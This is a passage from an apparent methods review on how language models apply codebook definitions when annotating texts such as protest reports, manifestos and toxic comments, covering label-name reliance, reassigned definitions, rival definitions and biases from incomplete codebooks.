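It is now less clear how large a model must be to follow flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, models had to judge whether a series of steps led back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuned models did much better.

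*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on film reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped, so slightly more than half of its answers followed the flip. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed meanings, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The 47.4% score supports the weaker conclusion that eight demonstrations disrupted the usual meaning without replacing it. None of these experiments covers the largest current models.

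Min and colleagues' point about the list of possible labels has held up better, and it means that a model can fail when the demonstrations leave out the correct label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models without instruction tuning eight demonstrations and then a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy ranged from 51% to 86% when half of the demonstrations had the label "cat" and half "dog", but was 12% or less in every model when all eight had the label "cat". Without any demonstrations, most of these models were right at least 90% of the time on such easy tasks.

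The best of the six, Qwen3-8B, scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. A gap of about 40 points remained after content-free correction. The effect was weaker in one instruction-tuned model when Liu used its normal chat format, but it still lowered the score by 18 points.

Such a prompt is easy to produce by accident. If 5% of articles report a protest, the probability that none of eight randomly chosen articles reports one is 0.95^8, or about two in three. A researcher who wants examples of a rare category therefore has to search for them instead of relying on random selection.

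Even a balanced set may not help much. *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) found that six demonstrations, one for each emotion, raised a Qwen model's macro F1 from 0.63 to 0.70. A Gemini model's score rose from 0.69 with six demonstrations to 0.77 with 600. Yet in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), three demonstrations did not improve the results in most tests of five Llama models, and sometimes made them considerably worse, probably because three examples could not represent the wide range of arguments in the data. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) describes earlier work in which the benefit levelled off at around 25 to 50 examples.

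Which examples a prompt includes may matter more than how many. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that examples similar to the text being classified usually improved F1, while randomly selected ones lowered it in all 12 comparisons. Changing the labels on the similar examples also redirected the models' answers, even when the prompt included written definitions.

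### Which rule do the instruction and examples identify?

Most of these experiments use tasks that a model has already learned in training, such as telling praise from complaint, so it can do well on them without learning anything from the prompt. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* avoids this by using sentences that each fit two possible tasks and giving them the meaningless labels X and Y.

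For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. The labels could depend on whether the subject is an animal or a human, or on whether the location is outdoors or indoors. "The hiker is in the meadow" would then be labelled Y if the labels depend on the subject, and X if they depend on the location.

Tamkin and colleagues built six such tasks from three pairs of features. The second pair was religious leaders and pronoun gender, and the third was proper names and negation. In the first experiment, every prompt had two labelled sentences that fitted both rules. The instruction either named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise", or had the words "category withheld" in its place. Each model received 720 prompts of each kind. The researchers also recruited 84 people, each of whom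 saw a single prompt.

Without the name of the feature, people and many models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. With it, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and two large models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including the original full-size GPT-3 and smaller models trained with human feedback. So only models that were both large and trained with human feedback could reliably use a sentence that fully identified the rule.

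The negation task was the one exception to the guessing. People were always right on it, even when the instruction left out the feature, while models were not. People apparently find a "not" so noticeable that they assume it must be the point, and in this case that bias happened to give them the correct rule.

The second experiment never named the feature and supplied up to 20 labelled sentences in a row. Both features varied at random, so each sentence after the first had a one-in-two chance of ruling out the wrong feature. The probability that both features still fit the labels after n sentences is 1/2^(n−1), which is a half after two sentences, about 6% after five and roughly one in 500,000 after twenty.

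Here text-davinci-002 was more accurate than the 96 human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since people may tire over 20 sentences. Every model was much less accurate than an ideal learner that picks the right rule as soon as the examples rule out the other one. The models were also poor at stating the rule. After 20 examples, the two best could sometimes name the feature in the religious-leader and proper-name tasks, but they struggled on the others. So even when a model's labels are correct, a researcher can't rely on it to state the rule it used.

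Tamkin and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback helped models use examples because some of the training prompts had combined unclear instructions with examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. A model seems to need training on ambiguous prompts to learn to work out which of two rules is meant.

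These sentences are artificial, but the same problem can appear in ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for employees. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and a server in Japan. Given a name from another country, the model sometimes kept the Japanese server and sometimes switched to a different one, and it switched more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from the same country made its answers nearly perfect.

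More recent work confirms that an example's value depends on which rules it excludes. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the intended task was to select the even number from a list. Accuracy was 0% with the demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, but 94% when [3, 4] → 4 replaced the second one. The original pair also fits the rule "select the first number", and the model's internal activity suggested that it was using that rule. The model therefore appears to have learned from the demonstrations, but to have settled on a rule the researchers did not intend.

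A small model in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) had a similar tendency. It had to give the past tense of a verb, and some examples in the prompt used verbs whose past and present forms are the same. These examples also fit the simpler rule of copying the word, and in most of its errors the model had copied the verb it was given.

Adding ambiguous examples to a prompt does not help much. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts with two, four or eight examples on two tasks, linking countries to sports and companies to people. Examples that singled out one rule always led to higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew.

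Some evidence also suggests that instructions and examples work differently inside the model, which would be a reason to use both. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared them using function vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers extract from a model's internal activity on a task and can add to a later run to make the model perform that task. The vectors from instructions and from examples came from partly different components of the model, and combining the two brought additional benefits. This supports the common practice of putting a definition and examples in the same prompt, at least when both describe the same rule.

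## Whether the model follows the definition, the label name or the examples

A language model prompted with a codebook and demonstrations can label a text using the definitions, the label names or the labels on the demonstrations. All three usually point to the same label. For example, a march by two thousand unpaid teachers meets almost any definition of protest, most people would call it a protest, and a report of it would resemble other reports with that label. A model could therefore label the report correctly using any one of the three.

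Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model followed the definition, the label name or the examples. Suppose that a project's definition of "protest" and the everyday sense of the word agree on 95 of 100 reports. A model that ignored the definition and used the everyday sense could still score 95%, and its five errors would be the cases for which the project needed its own definition.

To measure whether a model follows the definition, researchers have to give it a definition that conflicts with the label name or the examples, then check which one its labels match. Most such experiments have used fairly small open models and found low adherence to the definition. A recent study of newer models found that changing the definition changes a large share of the labels.

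### Renaming labels and removing definitions

Halterman and Keith tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, on the Pakistan codebook. They first had the models classify definitions copied from the codebook itself. Both models did well, so they could find the right entry in a long prompt, but the task only required matching identical sentences.

In the harder tests, Halterman and Keith changed the label names but kept the definitions the same. In one, they replaced the names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. In another, they shuffled the real names so that they no longer matched their definitions. A coder who worked only from the definitions would pick the same entries as before. Both models did worse in both tests, which suggests that they had been relying on the names.

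Shuffling the names has a weakness as a test, because a codebook that calls riots "assassination" contradicts ordinary English and a careful person might take it for a printing error. Another of Halterman and Keith's tests avoids this problem. They added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tested each text with the note, the sentence, both or neither, and only the version with both should lose its usual label.

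A text counted as a pass only if the model labelled all four versions correctly, because a model that never used the note would still get three right. Both models did poorly. But a text also failed if the model would have mislabelled it anyway, and the models' F1 on the unaltered task was only 0.53 and 0.57. The failure rate therefore overstates how often they missed the note.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see how much each contributed to Mistral-7B's F1. Removing parts generally lowered F1, as expected if the model used them. But once they had removed the clarifications and examples, removing the definitions too and leaving only the label names raised F1. Label names alone had also worked better for Yin and colleagues' topics.

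Some of Mistral-7B's errors show the same reliance on label names. It labelled a manifesto sentence supporting education funding as welfare, with education as an alternative, although the welfare entry excludes education. It labelled a news report "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

### Reassigning every definition

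Mishra and colleagues turned the shuffled-name test into a more precise audit. They used three collections that Halterman and Keith had prepared: US news reports of protests (8 codebook categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12) and sentences from party manifestos (49).

Let ℓⱼ be the name of category j and dⱼ its definition. The audit attaches each definition dⱼ to a different name ℓ_π(j), where π is a rearrangement that leaves no definition with its own name (π(j) ≠ j for every j). For example, if the definition of a rally is now under the name "march", a model that follows the definition should label a report of a rally "march". A model that answers "rally" has kept the original label, and one that gives any other name on the list has followed neither the definition nor the original label.

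Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,000 documents from each collection under ten different rearrangements, with no demonstrations in the prompt. These are the average results, with the last column added here for comparison:

| | Follows the definition | Keeps the original label | Another label | Invalid answer | Chance of guessing any one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
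| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

On the protest collection, the model followed the reassigned definition slightly less often than random guessing would, and it kept the original label in more than half of the cases. On the other two collections, it followed the reassigned definition only slightly more often than chance.

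On the Pakistan reports, the reassigned definitions clearly affected Mistral-7B's labels, but mainly by disrupting them. If the model had used only the label names, rearranging the definitions would not have changed its answers. Its F1 was about 0.55 with the normal codebook, but after the rearrangement it kept the original label for only 21% of documents, and most of its answers matched neither the old mapping nor the new one. The result for protests fits the label-name explanation better, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" are so informative.

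A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 200 documents per collection and one rearrangement, it followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases on both protests and Pakistan. It kept the original label in 57% of cases on protests and 45% on Pakistan. On the manifestos it never followed the new definition and kept the original label in 49.5% of cases.

### Richer codebooks and fine-tuning

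If the definitions are too short or unclear, a better codebook should help. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tests this on a codebook with 15 categories of political events, some only subtly different. An activist's hunger strike counts as THREATEN when announced, PROTEST when carried out, and YIELD when ended after negotiations. A model that relied only on words associated with protest could easily confuse the three.

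The researchers compared a plain list of label names, a list with short definitions, and a richer codebook with worked examples and rules for easily confused categories. Under one of these rules, peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not military mobilisation. Macro F1, averaged over four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the richer codebook.

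They then altered the codebooks and labelled 312 of the examples again:

| | Short definitions | Richer codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that changed when the entries appeared in reverse order | 25.5% | 21.2% |
| F1 with neutral label names | 0.566 | 0.519 |
| F1 with reassigned label names | 0.105 | 0.081 |

The richer codebook made the labels somewhat less dependent on the order of the entries, but it did not improve the other two scores. Accuracy can hide this dependence on order. With the richer codebook, reversing the entries changed a fifth of the labels, but accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625.

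The very low scores with reassigned names call for some caution, because the researchers changed the name at the head of each entry but not every mention of it elsewhere. For instance, the instructions still included a rule that a protest held to request something is PROTEST, which contradicted the reassigned entry for protest. The low scores could therefore come from the model's reliance on familiar names, from the contradictory instructions, or from both.

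None of the prompted models came close to an older entailment system, which scored 0.824 on the full set. That system tests hand-written statements about each event and uses a decision tree to separate announced actions from completed ones. This distinction is part of the program, so the system always applies it, whereas a prompted model may not apply the same distinction when it appears in a codebook.

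Fine-tuning raises accuracy much more. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on nearly 21,000 labelled reports from Pakistan, with the codebook in every training prompt, and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. They recommend this kind of training when zero-shot results are inadequate.

Mishra and colleagues found that such gains need not come from the definitions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three collections and repeated the audit. F1 with the normal codebook improved in all six cases. With reassigned definitions, the fine-tuned models kept the original label more often in every case, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. Adherence to the new definitions fell by 3 to 4 points on protests for both models and showed no reliable change in three other cases. It rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points, but that model also kept the original label nearly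 5 points more often.

One would expect this from the training data, because each definition always has the same name during training. A model can therefore reduce its errors by learning which texts get which label, without learning to use the codebook's definitions. Such a model is like the BERT classifier for protest news, which learned from pairs of articles and labels. If a project revises a definition after fine-tuning, its model may still apply the old one.

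### Retrieved examples and a simple vote

Demonstrations similar to the new text also raise accuracy. Mishra and colleagues retrieved 8 such demonstrations for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest report and 20 for each report from Pakistan.

They also tried a method that uses no language model for the labelling itself. The program finds the same examples and takes a nearest-neighbour vote, choosing the label that most of them have. These are the F1 scores on test documents, with Mistral-7B as the language model:

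| | Manifestos | US protests | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Codebook and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Vote among the same examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

On the Pakistan reports, retrieved examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 by 0.226, and a vote among the neighbours' labels alone scored 0.212 above the codebook-only prompt. Across the development and test documents, the vote recovered 88% to 93% of the gain on Pakistan and 74% to 75% on the manifestos. The protest gain was too small for a meaningful percentage. Most of the benefit therefore came from information in the neighbours' labels, and better use of the codebook can account for only a small part of it.

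The model was most useful when the neighbours disagreed. Among manifesto sentences where the vote between the two leading labels was closest, Mistral-7B was right 47.6% of the time and the neighbours' vote 28.9%. When all eight neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and the model 83.1%.

Retrieved examples can mislead a model. In one manifesto sentence, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru states its belief that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The reference label is market regulation. All eight retrieved sentences were also about Plaid Cymru's aims, but only one had that label, and Mistral-7B chose economic growth, the label of the most similar sentence. On average, however, examples from the same manifesto help. When Mishra and colleagues excluded them, Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.551 to 0.483.

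To test whether definitions or examples had more influence, Mishra and colleagues first gave every definition a new name but left the original labels on the retrieved examples. Mistral-7B's F1, scored against the new mapping, was between 0.021 and 0.025 on the three collections. When they relabelled the examples to match, F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704, so the model could use familiar words with new meanings when the examples did too.

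Definitions had some influence in the opposite conflict, where the definitions kept their original names but the examples did not. Mishra and colleagues swapped only two labels in each collection, such as "protest" and "rally". When the prompt contained only the examples, the swap lowered Llama-3.3-70B's F1 on the protest reports by 0.31. Adding the codebook reduced the loss to 0.07, but adding just a plain list of the label names reduced it to about 0.10, so the names alone accounted for most of the resistance to the wrong examples.

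Replacing the category names with neutral identifiers confirms how much the names mattered for "protest" and "rally". Mishra and colleagues exchanged the two definitions while the examples kept their original labels. Mistral-7B scored 0.22 against the new definitions with the familiar names and 0.48 with neutral identifiers. For "assassination" and "terrorism" in the Pakistan codebook, the same change raised the score only from 0.37 to 0.40. Neutral names may therefore help with some codebooks, but they are not a general remedy.

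### The model's own concept of toxicity

The experiments so far paired definitions with the wrong label names. More often, a project uses a familiar name for a concept slightly different from the one the model learned in training. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied this problem with nine language models and six datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition.

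The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They used six separate programs to turn the explanation and the dataset's definition into vectors, computed the similarity between the two vectors from each program, and averaged the results. They called this average definition-specific familiarity. It requires no labelled data, so a project could compute it before choosing a model.

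Within a dataset, models with a more similar concept tended to label more accurately. After the researchers controlled for differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), which corresponds to about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Models that were better able to reproduce the datasets' texts, a sign of memorisation, did not tend to label more accurately.

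The correlation was also positive when the prompt included the dataset's definition. This suggests that a model's prior concept still had an effect, because it should make no difference if the labels depended only on the definition in the prompt. But general ability could also explain the correlation, since better models may both describe toxicity more fully and classify comments more accurately. The analysis controls for the dataset but not for general ability.

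Casanova and colleagues then measured how often further guidance corrected a model's mistakes. They added definitions, demonstrations or both to a zero-shot prompt that contained only the task name. Across the prompted conditions, this guidance corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, so larger models were not always easier to correct.

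Even this figure gives too favourable an impression, because guidance also makes some correct answers wrong. The dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. In a task with two labels, every changed label either corrects an error or creates one, so for every 100 comments the definition must have corrected about 6.5 errors and created about 4.8.

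Errors made with high confidence were harder to correct, which partly explains why so many remained. Casanova and colleagues had the models give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each label. Guidance corrected 51.8% of errors with scores between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those with scores above 90. Asking again did not help much either, as three rounds that added demonstrations, the definition and a request to reconsider corrected 18.7% of the errors in that experiment.

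Some errors may have been impossible to fix with a better definition. The comments that models were least confident about included single words from game chats, such as "noob" and "bot", where the label depends on missing context. The human labels may also depart from the datasets' stated definitions, in which case a model that follows a definition perfectly will still seem to make mistakes. One hate speech definition borrowed from a different dataset produced slightly higher average accuracy than the datasets' own definitions.

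### Confidence under the wrong definition

Casanova and colleagues exchanged definitions between datasets to test whether a model is less confident when the prompt contains the wrong one. Some of the borrowed definitions required an attack on a group's identity, while others covered almost any disruptive behaviour.

| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed from zero-shot | Shift in the share of comments marked as positive | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
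|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | reference | 82.0% | 88.1 |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 78.5% | 88.1 |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 82.6% | 90.6 |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 76.4% | 88.5 |

The models responded to the definitions, marking fewer comments with the narrow ones and more with the broad one. Their stated confidence hardly changed. It was exactly the same with the Twitter definition as with the correct one, even though the Twitter definition changed twice as many labels and lowered accuracy.

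This is not surprising if the confidence applies to the label under the rule in the prompt. The prompt does not indicate which definition the researchers intended, so a high confidence score cannot show that the prompt contains the right one. Researchers can find such a mistake only by comparing the labels with something outside the prompt, such as a sample that people have labelled under the intended definition.

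### Rival definitions of the same concept

The toxicity results suggest that models respond to definitions more than the reassigned codebooks imply. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026). It uses four or five published definitions for each of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each definition as "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", the last for texts that lack the information a definition requires.

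For two definitions d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = number of texts with different labels ÷ number of texts labelled under both.

Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of rival definitions. Protest has five definitions, which make ten pairs. Some disagreement could come from wording alone, so Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased some definitions without changing their requirements. The average disagreement between wordings of the same definition is the paraphrase floor.

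For the concept of protest, Gemma changed 39.5% of its labels on average when a rival definition replaced the first, but only 5.6% when a paraphrase did. The figures were 44.1% and 8.7% for Qwen, and 47.1% and 12.0% for Sonnet. For every concept and every model, a rival definition changed between 1.8 and 7 times as many labels as a paraphrase did.

The choice of definition had a very large effect on the number of protests. Each model labelled the same 3,249 texts under five definitions, and these are the shares it included:

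| Source of the definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

The shares range from 5.5% to 72.0%, and ranking the definitions by share gives the same order for all three models. A researcher who reported only that an LLM had counted protests would omit the definition, which affected the result most.

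However, a model could change its labels whenever the definition changed and still apply every definition badly. Mamaev and colleagues had no reference labels for the rival definitions, so they could not measure accuracy. They do provide some evidence that the labels changed in the right direction.

The best evidence that models follow the definition comes from the two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook. The 2024 edition no longer covers labour strikes or pickets by striking workers. One text describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. All three models included it under the 2021 edition and excluded it under the 2024 edition, and their explanations cited the new exclusion. All three also included a protest by about a dozen people outside a high school when the definition required at least three participants, and excluded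 it when the definition required at least 50.

A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its label, but the counts are also consistent with the models following the stricter rule. Between the 2021 and 2024 editions, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 in the other direction. Qwen changed 284 to "exclude" and 8 to "include", and Sonnet changed 309 and 14. If the models had reacted only to a change of wording, the changes should have been more evenly split between the two directions.

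Sonnet included only about 55 fewer texts, a drop of 1.7 percentage points, although the changes between "include" and "exclude" alone should have lowered the number by 295. So about 240 more texts must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than the other way, which a stricter definition alone would not explain.

Another check used two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether the target must die, so every text that meets the stricter definition also meets the broader one. Under the broader definition, the models accepted between 90.4% and 95.5% of the texts they had accepted under the stricter one. Rejecting the remaining 5% to 10% was a logical error, or at least an inconsistency, even on a simple comparison.

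### What the "indeterminate" labels add

Most classification tasks require a yes or no, even when the text does not support either answer. Mamaev and colleagues' study also allowed a third label, "indeterminate", which shows how often this happens. For protest, the share of "indeterminate" labels ranged from 8.6% to 63.2%, depending on the model and definition. The highest share came from Gemma with the definition of the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive.

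News reports often omit facts that a definition requires, such as the size of the crowd. Under that definition, Gemma included 9.1% of the texts and labelled 63.2% "indeterminate". The share of protests would be 72.3% if a project counted every indeterminate text as a protest, and 9.1% if it counted none. The definition does not specify how to count these texts, so a project needs an additional rule.

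In the measure of definition sensitivity, a change from "exclude" to "indeterminate" counts as a disagreement, even though neither label adds an event to a dataset. The 39.5% figure for Gemma is therefore not the share of texts that changed between protest and no protest.

The samples make some of the other figures hard to generalise. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included many borderline protests and assassinations, whose classification is more likely to depend on the definition, so an ordinary news sample might show a smaller effect. For hate speech, they drew comments at random, and no model classified more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. With so few possible cases, definition sensitivity was only 2.9% to 5.0%.

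Sonnet's figure for fake news, 61.0%, is the highest in the study but means very little. The texts were single claims and usually lacked the information about a news outlet that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When the researchers repeated one batch with an identical prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". But for protest, repeating the same prompt changed only 5.0% of Sonnet's labels, compared with the 47.1% associated with rival definitions.

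### Can the two sets of results be reconciled?

Mishra and colleagues found that models rarely followed a reassigned definition, while Mamaev and colleagues found that rival definitions of protest changed many labels. The results may differ because a reassigned definition contradicts the label name. If a codebook defines "march" as a rally, a model cannot follow both the definition and the word's ordinary meaning. The rival definitions of protest are all compatible with the word "protest", so a model can apply any of them without going against what it has learned about the word.

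The answer format may make the contradiction worse. A model that followed the definition in Mishra and colleagues' audit had to answer with a name that normally means something else, whereas in Mamaev and colleagues' study it only had to answer "include" or "exclude", which kept their usual meanings.

If this were the whole explanation, even small and older models should follow definitions that are compatible with the label name. The toxicity experiments partly support this. On average, their nine models, which included Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, marked a larger share of comments when the definition was broader and a smaller share when it was narrower. But in the elephant test, two small models did poorly even though the note about elephants did not contradict any label name. It may be easier for a model to become generally stricter or more lenient than to apply a particular condition to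 a particular text.

The models also differ. Much of the evidence for low adherence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B are larger and newer. Size alone does not ensure adherence, since Llama-3.3-70B has more than twice as many parameters as either but still tended to follow the original labels in Mishra and colleagues' audit. However, it belongs to an older generation, so better training may have improved adherence in newer models.

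The evidence fits best if both differences matter:

| Models | Definition contradicts the label name | Definition is compatible with the label name |
|---|---|---|
| Open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Labels rarely follow the definition | Poor results on the elephant test |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Labels follow it in 0% to 24.5% of cases | Only pooled results, for toxicity |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested in these studies | Labels change with the definition, mostly in the expected direction where researchers could check |

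The missing result in the bottom row would be the most useful test of this explanation. If the three newer models also kept the original labels when researchers reassigned the definitions, the contradiction between definition and name would be the main cause. If they followed the new definitions, the difference between model generations would matter more. Repeating the test with neutral label names would show how much of any remaining error came from the names.

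None of the five studies runs the reassignment test on the most capable current models. The closest is Claude Sonnet 5, which was tested with one definition per prompt. Results for a single definition of protest may not carry over to a codebook with 12 or 49 competing categories, which is harder because the model also has to decide which of several partly fitting definitions applies.

Researchers also have not directly measured how accurately the newer models apply each rival definition. To do so, they would need experts to label the same texts under two definitions, and would then score the model only on texts where the experts' two labels differ. A model that used the everyday concept of protest would give the same answer under both definitions, so one of its two answers would be wrong for each of these texts.

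None of the studies gave human coders the reassigned codebooks. Some coders would probably also write "rally" by habit when the codebook required "march". Without a human score, it is hard to tell how much of Mistral-7B's low adherence on protests (10.8%) is due to a weakness of the model and how much to the strangeness of the task.

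## Cases that the written definition leaves undecided

A model that follows a codebook perfectly can still produce labels that nobody intended, because the codebook may not cover a case, two of its rules may conflict, or its writers may have relied on conventions they never wrote down. The model still labels these cases, and the labels look the same as those for cases the codebook does decide.

### Conventions that never reached the page

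In *Home Style*, Hunter (2021) studied how national leaders describe European Union (EU) summits to audiences at home. He split 414 speeches into 6,012 paragraphs and sorted them into four categories. A paragraph is "credit claiming" if leaders credit themselves or their government for a good outcome, "credit sharing" if they credit Europe, EU institutions or other member states, and "blame shifting" if they blame the EU or other members for something bad. A paragraph that assigns neither credit nor blame is "descriptive".

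These categories are harder to apply than they seem. In 2013 the Spanish prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, reported that a summit had adopted measures on youth employment. He described the scheme as a Spanish proposal and said that Spain would receive almost two billion euros. Hunter labels this credit claiming, but Rajoy was also reporting a joint decision, so a newcomer to the project might well have chosen credit sharing.

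A coding team can settle such cases in conversation. Its members might agree that any leader who mentions a national proposal is claiming credit, and then apply this rule for months without adding it to the codebook. In the later published version of the study, Hunter's coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and codebook revision. In a 2026 replication by Yang and colleagues, independent coders working from the released codebook reached an alpha of only about 0.43.

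Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite both figures and suggest that some category boundaries depended on training and discussion that the released text does not record. By the formula for alpha, the trained coders disagreed 22% as often as chance would predict, and the independent coders 57% as often. But the comparison was not an experiment and the two groups were different people, so other differences between them, such as their knowledge of EU politics, could explain part of the gap.

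An LLM annotator also has only the released text. If it labels Rajoy's statement "credit sharing", a researcher who scores it against Hunter's labels will record a model error, even if the codebook doesn't rule that label out.

### Errors of definition and errors of application

For tasks with one correct label per document, Halterman and Keith trace every wrong label to an error in the definition ("conceptualization") or in its application ("operationalization"). If the codebook for a study of peaceful protest never mentions violence, and a coder therefore includes a riot, the coder has applied the codebook correctly and the error lies in the definition.

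Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks. ACE comes from a research programme on extracting information from text, ACLED is a dataset on political violence and protest, CAMEO is a scheme for machine-coded event data, and CCC is the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook for the United States.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | included | excluded | separate subclass | included |
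| Online protests | probably excluded | excluded | not mentioned | included |
| Labour strikes | included | excluded | separate subclass | not coded |
| Hunger strikes | not mentioned | excluded | separate subclass | not mentioned |

A report that angry youths smashed shop windows could therefore have a different correct label under each of the four codebooks. Halterman and Keith do not consider any of them more accurate than the others, because each serves a different purpose.

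A codebook's general conditions may settle a case that it does not mention. ACE requires a large number of people in a public place, which excludes a lone prisoner on hunger strike and includes a thousand people fasting in a square to demand a new law. But for online campaigns, CAMEO has only a general subclass for political dissent not specified elsewhere, so a coder could reasonably include or exclude them.

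### Why a better model or a correction leaves the bias in place

Halterman and Keith simulated research on whether peaceful protests raise the vote against an incumbent government, to see how an incomplete definition affects a study's conclusions. Each run generates 10,000 documents as lists of features, without text. On average, 1,445 describe peaceful protests and 500 describe violent events. A peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5, in arbitrary units. The complete codebook excludes violent events from "protest", but the incomplete one does not address violence, and coders who use it label the violent events as protests too.

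In a simulation reported by Halterman and Keith, experts label 1,000 documents, applying a codebook without error. An LLM uses the same codebook to label all 10,000, with a fixed rate of random error. A statistical correction then adjusts the estimate for differences between the LLM's labels and the experts'. Over 250 runs, the estimates were unbiased when the codebook was complete and biased when it was incomplete. Making the LLM more accurate reduced the spread of the estimates but did not remove the bias.

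If an LLM applies the incomplete codebook perfectly, it labels 1,945 documents as protests, or 19.4%, when the true share is 14.4%. The experts use the same codebook and wrongly include the same violent events, so their labels never differ from the LLM's and the correction is zero.

The estimated effect on votes goes wrong for the same reason. According to Halterman and Keith's equations, the average effect of the events labelled as protests is

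(1,445 × 1 + 500 × (−5)) ÷ 1,945 ≈ −0.54.

A researcher would conclude that protests reduce the vote against the government, when peaceful protests actually raise it.

### Testing the assumptions

This reversal depends on the simulated codebook being extremely incomplete. Under it, every violent event counts as a protest, even one with none of the other features of a protest. Only about 76 of the 500 violent events have all those features, so far fewer would count if the codebook merely lacked a rule excluding violent protests. The true effect is 1, and the equations imply the following estimates for a regression that, as Halterman and Keith describe it, does not include violence as a separate variable.

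| Events labelled "protest" | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Peaceful protests only (the complete codebook) | +1.29 |
| Peaceful and violent protests | +0.95 |
| Peaceful protests and all violent events (the incomplete codebook) | −0.54 |

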